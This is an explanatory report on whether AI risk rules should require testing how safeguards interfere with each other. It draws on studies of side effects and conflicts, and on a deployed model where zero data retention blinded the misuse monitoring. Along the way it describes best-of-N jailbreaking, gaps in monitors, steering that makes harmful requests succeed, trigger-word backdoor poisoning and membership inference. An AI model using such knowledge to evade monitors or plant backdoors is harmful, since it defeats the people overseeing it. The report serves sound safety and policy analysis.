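# Should AI risk rules require tests of how safeguards interfere with each other?

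## What does it mean for AI safeguards to interfere with each other?

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a training method that reduces bias, a limit on how long a company keeps personal data, a log, or a human reviewer. Most deployed AI systems have several. The risk a safeguard is designed to reduce is its target risk, and every other risk is a non-target risk. A safeguard can cause problems by raising a non-target risk or by weakening another safeguard on the same system. Makers of medical devices and industrial control systems have worked under rules about such problems for years. Whether AI rules should require developers to test for them is a newer question and remains unsettled.

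Claude Fable 5, a language model Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example. It launched with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. These checks run in real time. A slower safeguard automatically searches many stored requests for patterns of misuse, and some attacks show up only in this search. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works.

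Some business customers, though, relied on a privacy safeguard called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as an arrangement in which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. This protects the customer's secrets but also deletes the material that the pattern search needs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or about which security tools can detect it. If the first conversation is gone by the time the second begins, no monitor can connect them.

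Anthropic at first settled the clash in favour of monitoring and required 30 days of storage for all business traffic on the model. Stored conversations are a privacy risk, so the company had to add further safeguards: only a small group of approved reviewers may read flagged material, a tamper-proof log records every access, and Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Many customers in regulated industries still found the arrangement hard to use. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic then announced a redesign that lets customers hold the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses it. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August 2026. During the changeover, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications,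 while the real-time classifiers keep running.

The two companies are rivals and disagree about the remedy, but both say that a provider that stores nothing misses some attacks, because it cannot search records it has deleted. Both have products to sell, though Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected the storage rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how many attacks such a provider misses, so the size of the loss is unknown.

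### Side effects, interference and shared failure

A *side effect* is a change that a safeguard causes in a non-target risk. One example is the privacy risk that came with Anthropic's 30-day storage. OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged another in advance in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), where he wrote that ChatGPT may in some cases ask users for identity documents so that it can treat minors differently. He called this a privacy compromise for adults that was worth making. Other side effects are harder to predict. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs altered to fool it, may make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (Aalto University, *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems*, 2026).

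Side effects can also be beneficial. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) give a model a score for each risk and compare all the scores before and after a developer adds a defence. They call a statistically significant rise in a risk the defence doesn't target a "conflict", and a statistically significant fall a "synergy". They criticise researchers for almost always testing a defence only against the risk it targets, and their measurements on language models suggest that such tests miss many side effects.

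*Interference*, by contrast, occurs when one safeguard makes another less effective. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two ways this can happen. A later safeguard may overwrite changes made by an earlier one, or the earlier one may depend on something the later one is designed to remove. The second fits the Fable case, since the pattern search depends on stored prompts, which zero retention eliminates.

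Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, measured a case of the same type. They combined a watermark against theft with differentially private training. To watermark an image classifier, its owner trains it to give preset labels to 100 images unrelated to its task. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, the owner has evidence of theft. The watermark works only because the model memorises these images, but differentially private training is meant to stop a model from memorising individual records. Private training limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise. Each safeguard worked as intended alone, but adding private training weakened the watermark. Across three datasets, models with only the watermark labelled 97% to 99% of the unrelated images as the owner intended; with private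 training added, the figure fell to between 12% and 36%.

A *shared failure* occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once, even if no safeguard weakens another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats them all, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection. Real systems fall somewhere in between. On a system like Fable 5, a disguise that gets a request past the real-time classifier might also get it past the later search of stored traffic, particularly if the developers trained both on similar examples.

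Harmful side effects, interference and shared failures are together called *adverse interactions*. They differ from the familiar trade-off between safety and usefulness. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they fire in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A biologist whose request is caught gets a weaker model's answer, but no other risk goes up and no other safeguard stops working. Developers know this loss of usefulness well and monitor it, but doing so does not reveal adverse interactions. In the watermark experiment, adding the watermark to privately trained models left their accuracy within about a percentage point of what it had been, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the theft protection had collapsed.

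The literature does not always separate interference between safeguards from lost usefulness. Meng and colleagues count the refusal of harmless questions as one of their nine risks, where others would call it lost usefulness. Szyller and Asokan say two safeguards conflict if either one loses too much effectiveness or if accuracy drops by more than ten percentage points. Counts of conflicts from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each count includes.

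### Measuring the difference

Write L(S) for the level of some risk when the set of safeguards S is in place. Let B be the safeguard that targets this risk, and A a safeguard that targets something else. Then:

- A's side effect is L(A) − L(none).
- A's interference with B is L(A,B) − L(B).
- The interaction contrast is L(A,B) − L(A) − L(B) + L(none).

In this invented example, the risk is data leakage, measured as the share of test attempts that extract personal data. Safeguard A is a bias correction, and safeguard B is a privacy filter.

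| Safeguards in place | Data leakage |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A only | 24% |
| B only | 5% |
| A and B | 12% |

A's side effect is 24 − 20 = 4 percentage points, and its interference with B is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The interaction contrast is the difference between these two figures, 12 − 24 − 5 + 20 = 3 points. Of the 7 points by which A worsens leakage in the protected system, 4 are the side effect that A has anyway. The other 3 arise because the filter reduces leakage less when A is present, by 12 points (from 24 to 12) instead of 15 (from 20 to 5).

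The contrast comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to ask whether two causes of a disease do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects; *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula under that name. The contrast assumes that separate effects add. Addition predicts 9% leakage with both safeguards in place (20, plus 4 for A, minus 15 for B), and the observed 12% exceeds that by 3 points. But one could just as well use proportions. A multiplies leakage by 1.2 and B multiplies it by 0.25, so the prediction becomes 20 × 1.2 × 0.25 = 6%, half the observed figure. If the observed figure had been 7%, the pair would have looked better than expected by addition but worse than expected by multiplication. Epidemiologists know this difficulty well, and the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of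 Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* adds that neither model points to a particular biological mechanism.

The interference figure seems better suited to a rule. It requires two measurements instead of the contrast's four, and it doesn't require prior agreement on how risks should combine. It measures how much worse the risk is because A is there. The contrast is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether B has stopped working properly.

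The side-effect figure can be near zero even when two safeguards interfere with each other. In the Fable 5 example, A is zero retention, B is the pattern search, and the risk is successful misuse. On a system with no pattern search, deleting prompts should make almost no difference to misuse, so A's side effect is about zero. A developer who tested zero retention by itself would pass it, because the harm occurs only when it is combined with the pattern search.

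The interference formula also fails to detect shared failure. Suppose two of Dung and Mai's safeguards each let through the same 10% of attacks. Together they still let through 10%, so L(A,B) − L(B) is zero. Zero is correct, since A has not made B worse, but A has also added no protection. To notice this, a tester has to compare the joint failure rate with the 1% that independent failures would give.

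### What a rule can ask for

Rules about AI risk come in several legal forms. A law binds everyone it covers, and authorities can punish those who break it. The main example here is the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but they have a strong reason to do so once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, because a company that follows it is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers advice and has no penalties of its own, though a contract or another law can refer to it and give it force. A conformity assessment adds no rules but checks that a product meets the legal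 requirements before it goes on sale. The provider or an outside body carries it out. An assessor can only verify what the rules spell out, so vague wording in the law or the standard also weakens the check.

The wording of the duty matters at least as much as its legal form. A developer may be able to meet a duty to consider interactions with a reasoned paragraph in the risk file. Article 9(4) of the EU AI Act, which requires "due consideration", is of this kind. A duty to review requires somebody to go through the safeguards, look for ways they could affect one another, and record what they found. A duty to test requires the developer to run the system with different sets of safeguards and measure the risks, which produces numbers like those in the table. Review takes less work than testing and is sometimes enough. For example, anyone who read the design documents for zero retention and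 the pattern search together would have spotted the clash without running an experiment.

Review also misjudges conflicts, and the watermark study gives some idea of how often. Before running anything, Szyller and Asokan wrote down why each of six pairs of safeguards might conflict. They then trained more than 1,000 models and found that, by their own thresholds, three of the pairs conflicted and three did not. In one of the conflicts, between adversarial training and the watermark, they had suspected that the watermark would suffer and had mentioned only in passing that resistance to altered inputs might suffer too. The watermark was almost unaffected, but resistance to altered inputs fell from 69% to 51% on one dataset and from 82% to 65% on another, which they called surprising. The study covered only six pairs and used small image classifiers, so its hit rate is weak evidence about a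 system like Fable 5. But the two researchers knew these mechanisms about as well as any reviewer could, and they could not tell on paper which three pairs would conflict.

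## Does a safeguard against one AI risk raise other risks?

In small language models, a safeguard against one risk often changes other risks, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. The largest set of measurements comes from Meng and colleagues, who call their method CrossRiskEval. They compared 32 models that each had one safeguard with the same models before the safeguard was added, using nine measures. The models' makers had added the safeguards by further training or by editing the model. The models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

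| Category | Measure | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | More toxic replies, as rated by an automatic tool |
| Safety | Misuse | Fewer refusals of harmful instructions |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | More refusals of harmless questions |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | More errors in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | More agreement with stereotyped statements |
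| Fairness | Bias query | Fewer refusals of questions built on a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judgements about privacy further from people's own |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Fewer refusals of direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | More real email addresses given up to extraction prompts |

They looked for side effects only outside a safeguard's own category, which gave six comparisons per model. For a safety method, for example, they measured the effect on the three fairness measures and the three privacy measures.

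Meng and colleagues made 18 of the models by applying six methods to each of three base models: Meta's Llama at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma at 2 billion. The two safety methods were direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and Safe Unlearning, which is meant to erase harmful knowledge. The two fairness methods were Unbias and Task Vector, and the two privacy methods were NPO and RMU, both forms of unlearning. The inventors of various safeguards had already published the other 14 models.

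Both versions of a model answered the same prompts in five matched runs, with the same random seed for each pair. Meng and colleagues then used a paired t-test to check whether the average gap between the versions was large compared with its variation from run to run. They counted a rise in risk as a conflict and a fall as a synergy if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and they treated all other results as inconclusive. Of the 192 comparisons, they set aside 26 in which the risk started at 0.05 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed by less than 0.05. Of the remaining 166, 77.1% were significant.

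| Models | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 already published | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Conflicts barely outnumber synergies in the models trained for the study, but they make up 41 of the 49 significant changes in the published models. The published models vary in base model and training set-up, so this gap does not show that their safeguards are worse. Some of them may also have become less capable overall. Meng and colleagues checked their own 18 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, and found drops of at most 2.4 percentage points, but they report no such check for the 14 published models.

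### The direction depends on the method and the model

In the controlled group, fairness methods did the most to raise other risks, with 22 conflicts and 8 synergies. Safety methods had 9 conflicts and 17 synergies, and privacy methods had about as many of one as the other. Fairness methods raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, but privacy methods raised a fairness risk in only 5 of 15.

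A safeguard's purpose is not enough to predict its side effects. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the privacy method NPO raised the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse from 37% to 50%, while RMU, which has the same purpose, lowered it to 34%. Side effects also depend on the base model. DPO made the small Llama's privacy judgements 28.3% worse but improved those of the larger Llama by 8.9% and those of Gemma by 3.3%.

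The same algorithm can reduce a risk in one study and increase it in another. When Meng and colleagues used DPO for safety, agreement with stereotypes fell by between 20% and 61% on all three base models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used DPO and an older method of learning from human preferences on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on conversations from Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful reply. The models went from agreeing with less than 40% of stereotypical statements to agreeing with more than 80%. On average, they got 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but they leaked 12% more private information and their truthfulness fell by 25%.

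Li and colleagues suspect that data rewarding helpfulness taught the models to agree with whatever a user claims, and their bias test asked the models whether they agreed. The two teams used different base models and different data, so it's unclear which difference reversed the result. Developers therefore can't rely much on someone else's measurements of side effects in another model.

### How large are the changes?

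The 77.1% figure counts small changes along with large ones. For example, it counts RMU as causing a conflict because it raised the larger Llama's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5% to 42.4%. In the scores that Meng and colleagues published for their own 18 models, only 32 of the 97 comparisons showed a change of 0.05 or more, 17 upward and 15 downward. A developer would have good reason to care about many of these larger changes. Task Vector, for example, raised the small Llama's compliance with direct requests for private information from 5% to 20%.

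Relative changes can mislead when a risk starts close to zero. DPO raised Gemma's bias query score by 100%, but only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Meng and colleagues left this and similar comparisons out of their totals.

They report no correction for multiple comparisons. If no safeguard had any effect, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight significant results by chance. They found 128, so a correction would probably remove some of the marginal cases and leave most of the rest. A more serious problem is that the five runs vary only the random choices a finished model makes while writing, and some of the published models gave the same score to three decimal places every time. The test can therefore show that one particular trained model differs from its base model, but not that the method would have the same effect if somebody trained the model again. Showing that would take several separately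 trained copies.

Automatic scoring also adds some noise. The results list DAMA-7B, a published model edited to reduce gender bias, as refusing 96% of harmless questions but only about 9% of harmful ones. I doubt the model really behaves this way, so I would not put much weight on its refusal scores.

Another possible explanation is that any further training disturbs a model, whether or not the training is a safeguard. Meng and colleagues tested this in four cases by training the same base models on school mathematics problems for a similar number of steps at a similar learning rate.

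| Base model and safeguard | Risk | Change with safeguard | Change with mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two cases the mathematics training lowered the risk that the safeguard had raised. In the other two it raised the risk by roughly a third as much as the safeguard had. So ordinary training probably accounts for part of some side effects, but the safeguards themselves seem to cause most of the increase in risk. The team had already seen a large rise in all four cases, so these cases are a poor guide to the average.

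### Weak tests miss some of the harm

Whether testers find a side effect can depend on how thoroughly they look. The clearest example is a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, to which the inventors of Safe Unlearning had applied their method. The model refused every direct request for private information both before and after Safe Unlearning, so its privacy query score stayed at zero. Meng and colleagues then tried to extract real email addresses from it with prompts that began with phrases such as "the email address of" followed by a name, and they sometimes included a few real names and addresses as examples. The share of correct answers rose from 33.8% before Safe Unlearning to 54.1% after it, a relative increase of 60.1%.

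The same pattern appeared for fairness on this model. The model refused all the questions built on stereotypes both before and after Safe Unlearning, but its agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19.1% to 48.8%. An auditor who only counted refusals would have found nothing wrong in either case. Counting refusals tests how a model handles obvious requests, and Safe Unlearning is designed to make models handle the harmful ones well. The count is little help in predicting what the model will give someone who asks in another way.

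Meng and colleagues give another, less convincing example. On the small Llama model, Safe Unlearning reduced compliance with direct privacy requests from 5.0% to 3.4%, but successful extraction rose from 20.0% to 22.6%. Both changes are small, and the extraction score typically varied by about four or five percentage points between runs.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) showed that earlier studies could severely underestimate privacy risk because they relied on one narrow kind of attack. Against better attacks, existing privacy defences worked less well than their inventors had reported. If a rule requires developers to test safeguards for side effects but lets them choose the test, they could pass by choosing a weak one.

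### Why adversarial training leaks training data

The loss of privacy from adversarial training is one of the side effects that researchers understand best. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured it on image classifiers using membership inference, in which an attacker has a record and guesses whether it was in the training set. If half the records tested were in the training set, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

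Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it labels the training images correctly. Adversarial training looks for the worst small alteration of each training image and adjusts the model to label that correctly too. In symbols, it chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max loss(θ, x′, y), taken over all x′ close to x.

The goal is a model whose answers stay the same when any image is slightly altered, but training can only enforce this for the training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the resulting model was robust mainly around the images it had trained on, correctly labelling 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images.

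An attacker can use this difference to guess which images the model was trained on. The model tends to be more confident about its training images than about others, so the attacker sets a confidence threshold and guesses that any image above it was in the training set. This attack was right 57.4% of the time against the ordinary model and 74.9% of the time against the adversarially trained one, where a version that used altered images reached 75.7%. Song and colleagues convert accuracy into an advantage over random guessing, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). The attacker's best advantage rose from 14.9% to 51.3%, about three and a half times as much.

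The strength of the test mattered here as well. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the standard attack improved only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a change a tester might reasonably dismiss. The attack with altered images reached 64.5%. Song and colleagues had designed it for robust models, so a tester using only the standard tools of the time would have missed most of the leak.

### From one case to a general explanation

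Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of such side effects in classifiers, propose that most of them come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. To measure it, one compares models trained with and without the record:

memorisation = P(correct on the record, if trained on it) − P(correct on the record, if not trained on it).

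A value near one means that the model gets the record right only because it was trained on it. A safeguard may increase memorisation, reduce it or depend on it, and many attacks exploit it, so changing memorisation for one purpose also affects other safeguards and attacks. The watermark result described earlier fits this pattern.

Duddu and colleagues turn the idea into a method for predicting side effects. They list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the training set and the number of parameters, and record whether each one goes up or down with a given safeguard and with a given risk. A factor that moves in the same direction for both suggests that the safeguard will raise the risk, while a factor that moves in different directions suggests that the safeguard will lower it.

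Duddu and colleagues' table lists six factors that adversarial training and membership inference have in common. Four of them suggest that adversarial training should make membership inference harder, partly because it moves training images further from the boundary between classes. The other two suggest a higher risk: the difference in how the model behaves on training data and other data, and the size of the model. Duddu and colleagues correctly conclude that the risk rises, arguing that inference attacks depend mainly on the difference in behaviour, so it should outweigh the other factors. Their argument seems correct, but making it in advance requires knowing a lot about the attack, and they acknowledge that an exact procedure would be difficult.

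The method still has some value. It agrees with the published findings in most cases, although much of its table came from the same literature. The researchers also used it to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. Their survey covers 56 pairings of a safeguard with a risk, and they found no earlier study for 14 of them.

### Shared parts in language models

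Language models overfit less than classifiers, though they memorise some of their training text. Some of the side effects above, such as refusals and stereotypes, have no obvious connection to memorised records. Two teams have proposed that different behaviours share the same internal parts, so that training one disturbs another.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied truthfulness and refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to making things up, and shifted the activity in the opposite direction while the model answered. They then measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, and how often harmful requests from two test sets succeeded.

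| Strength of push towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests that succeed (AdvBench) | Harmful requests that succeed (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At low strengths, the safeguard barely improved truthfulness and caused little harm. Between strengths 2 and 3, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from under 3% to 28% on one test set and 41% on the other. A developer who tested the safeguard at one setting and released it at a slightly higher one could therefore miss the problem. Two published methods for improving truthfulness also made the model easier to misuse.

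Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, components that carry information between words. Many heads that contribute to false answers also contribute to refusals, and the push weakened both. When they suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap in the original model, harmful requests succeeded far more often. This is decent evidence that refusal depends on those heads, though it doesn't show that the overlap explains the whole trade-off.

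Meng and colleagues found something similar at the level of single neurons and used it to attempt a fix. In each of several cases, they looked for neurons that mattered for both the target risk and the risk that had gone up. They turned each neuron's activity up and down and selected the neurons for which a change lowered one risk while raising the other. Then they repeated the safeguard's training with these neurons' parameters held fixed.

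Freezing between 52 and 165 neurons reduced the side effect in all five cases the team tried. In the NPO case, misuse had risen from 37.1% to 50.2%; with the neurons frozen, it was 41.9%. Across the five cases, the repair undid between 35% and 196% of the increase, where a figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the safeguard. One of the successes is minor, since the original rise was less than one percentage point. Each repaired model still met the team's standard for the target risk.

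The repair requires the developer to know which side effect to look for, so it can't replace testing. For the repaired models, Meng and colleagues report only the target risk, the affected risk and general ability. Freezing neurons might have side effects on the other measures, and somebody would have to test for those too.

### What the Amulet library tests

Such tests used to require combining code from several research groups that had made different assumptions. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library that covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness with a common design. A user trains one model without a safeguard and another with it, then runs the same attack on both. The library includes a measure of how well each attack worked, so the user can compare the two results.

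In their experiments on image and tabular data, Waheed and colleagues generally ignored changes of less than five percentage points or within one standard error. CrossRiskEval sets no minimum size and accepts any change that passes the t-test. Waheed and colleagues applied their stricter threshold when testing whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from a model's output. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two points. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one training setting and fell back to 67.8% at a stronger one, with large errors throughout. They concluded that they could not tell whether adversarial training helps the attacker, and any testing rule will have to allow for inconclusive results like this.

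Waheed and colleagues also found that differentially private training helps protect a 3-billion-parameter Llama against a backdoor, but that this protection disappears under a stronger attack. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger word to some training sentences and gives them a label of the attacker's choice, hoping that the model will later assign that label whenever it sees the trigger.

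| Poisoned records (out of 67,349) | Attack success without private training | With the stricter privacy setting | With the looser privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

The privacy safeguard almost completely stops the attack when 67 records are poisoned but does almost nothing when 3,367 are. It limits each record's influence, but the effects of thousands of similar records still add up. A tester who tried only one of these amounts would conclude that private training is either an excellent defence against backdoors or useless.

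### Larger models and complete systems

No one seems to have published a replication of CrossRiskEval on models above 13 billion parameters, and related work has mostly used models of similar size. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes training three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against gender bias, then testing them for bias on nine attributes. These tests can detect side effects within a risk category, which CrossRiskEval does not look for. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also covers such side effects. It reports that religious bias was especially sensitive to attempts to reduce other biases, showing both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations.

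Li and colleagues expected their results to hold in larger models, because earlier research had found that size alone does not make models more trustworthy. That is a reason to test larger models, but the results are uncertain. A larger model might have more room to keep different behaviours apart, or it might memorise more and leak more. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the two published truthfulness methods on larger models, but their detailed analysis is of the 8-billion-parameter model.

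These experiments differ from commercial products in more than size. CrossRiskEval tests one safeguard at a time, whereas developers usually combine several. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) examines language models that receive one safeguard after another. Meng and colleagues also deliberately left out filters outside the model, such as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. These filters don't change the model's parameters, so they can't disturb shared neurons or make the model memorise more. Any side effects must come from elsewhere, such as the data the filters store or the requests they block. None of the nine CrossRiskEval measures would detect a privacy risk from stored conversations.

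## What happens when several safeguards protect the same system?

Developers combine safeguards because each one is unreliable on its own. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for this as part of the International AI Safety Report, whose advisers include representatives of 30 countries. It reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As a remedy, it describes defence-in-depth, which means placing several imperfect safeguards one behind another. Developers train the model to avoid harmful behaviour, add classifiers and filters when they build it into a product, and monitor how people use it. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm or recover from it. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

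The picture assumes that adding a slice doesn't open new holes in the others, or in other words that the safeguards don't interfere. It also assumes that the holes are mostly in different places. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same inputs:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when ρ is 0 and 4.6% when ρ is 0.4. The second safeguard helps if it stops any attack that the first misses, so layers can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. But a developer who reports the product of the separate failure rates as the risk of the whole system is assuming that ρ is zero.

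### Pairs of protections on image classifiers

Most of the direct evidence on interference comes from small image classifiers. Szyller and Asokan combined two safeguards that change how a model trains, differentially private training and adversarial training, with three methods for proving that somebody has stolen a model or dataset. The first is the watermark described earlier. The second, radioactive data, slightly alters some of the training images so that a model trained on them does measurably better on the altered versions than on the originals. The third, dataset inference, leaves the data unchanged and tests statistically whether a suspect model has learned from the owner's images.

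They tested all six pairs on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and trained each pair ten times. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with one safeguard to the result with both.

| Pair | Measure | Digits | Clothes | Photographs | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training and watermark | Watermark images labelled as intended | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Yes |
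| Private training and radioactive data | Detection score (0.01 or more needed) | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No |
| Private training and dataset inference | Confidence of the test | Still very high | Still very high | Still very high | No |
| Adversarial training and watermark | Altered images labelled correctly | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | Yes |
| Adversarial training and radioactive data | Detection score (0.01 or more needed) | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Yes |
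| Adversarial training and dataset inference | Confidence of the test | Still very high | Still very high | Still very high | No |

Adversarial training conflicts with radioactive data because it teaches a model to ignore small changes to images, while radioactive data needs the model to learn from them. The data's owner marks images with small alterations, using a procedure much like an attacker's. An adversarially trained model never learns the mark, so the owner can't prove that it was trained on those images, though its resistance to attack stays high.

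Szyller and Asokan expected private training to erase these marks, as it erases the watermark, but it didn't. They explain that the radioactive images, unlike the watermark images, all push the model in the same direction, so it can learn the mark even though each image has little influence. The same safeguard can therefore affect two methods with similar purposes differently, and a rule that listed conflicts by category, such as "privacy against ownership", would get one of these cases wrong.

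The result can also depend on the test data. On the digits, adding the watermark to adversarial training lowered resistance to altered images by seven percentage points, which is within the ten points that Szyller and Asokan allowed. A tester who used only the digits would have passed this pair of safeguards. The photograph results have a different weakness. Private training alone cut accuracy from 92% to 38%, and nobody would deploy a model that inaccurate.

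Weakening one safeguard to preserve the other did not produce a good compromise. Szyller and Asokan then used private training only for the ordinary images and trained normally on the watermark images. The watermark recovered to 97% on the digits and 99% on the clothes, but only to 67% on the photographs. The researchers question whether the model still counts as differentially private, since part of its training had no privacy protection. A similar separation resolved neither of the conflicts with adversarial training.

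They also point out that different companies may add the safeguards. A data supplier might mark its images, a training platform might add a watermark, and the company that deploys the model might want adversarial training. They write that suppliers would then need to say in advance which training methods their product is incompatible with. If the rules required only the last company to test, its tests would come after the others had chosen their safeguards.

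### Predicting a conflict from the design

Training models to test every pair of safeguards takes a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues looked for a way to predict conflicts from the safeguards' design. The older rule of thumb was to use safeguards that act at different stages, such as one that changes the data before training, one that changes the training, and one that works on the finished model. Private training and the watermark follow that rule and still conflict. Their replacement for the rule, Def\Con, consists of up to four questions about a safeguard A and a safeguard B that comes after it.

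1. Do A and B work at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise go to question 3.
2. Does B change the whole model or all the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because B will probably overwrite what A did. If B changes only some records or answers, or changes nothing, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does A make use of something that other safeguards treat as a risk? If not, predict that they are compatible. Otherwise go to question 4.
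4. Does B reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

Here, A is the watermark and B is private training. They work at different stages, which leads to question 3. The watermark is a backdoor the owner planted on purpose, and backdoors are a risk, which leads to question 4. Private training weakens backdoors, so Def\Con correctly predicts a conflict. The same reasoning would probably predict the conflict between zero retention and the pattern search on Claude Fable 5.

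Duddu and colleagues first checked the predictions against eight pairs from earlier studies, and then against 30 new pairs that they tested on pictures of clothes and photographs of faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if either safeguard did worse than it did alone on either dataset.

The paper's abstract gives accuracies of 90% and 86%, while a summary that Aalto University published in June 2026 gives 7 of 8 and 27 of 30. The percentages are balanced accuracies, meaning each is the average of two shares: the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that the method got right.

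| Test | Compatible pairs predicted correctly | Conflicting pairs predicted correctly | Total | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 8 | 90% |
| New pairs, standard settings | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 27 of 30 | 81% |
| New pairs, after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 28 of 30 | 86% |

The 86% comes from a further round in which the researchers adjusted the settings of the conflicting pairs. One pair combined two kinds of watermark, and a new setting raised the weaker watermark's accuracy on the faces from 62% to 70%. Its accuracy when used alone was 78%, with a wide margin of error, and the researchers no longer counted the pair as a conflict. The pair's result now matched the prediction, which had not changed.

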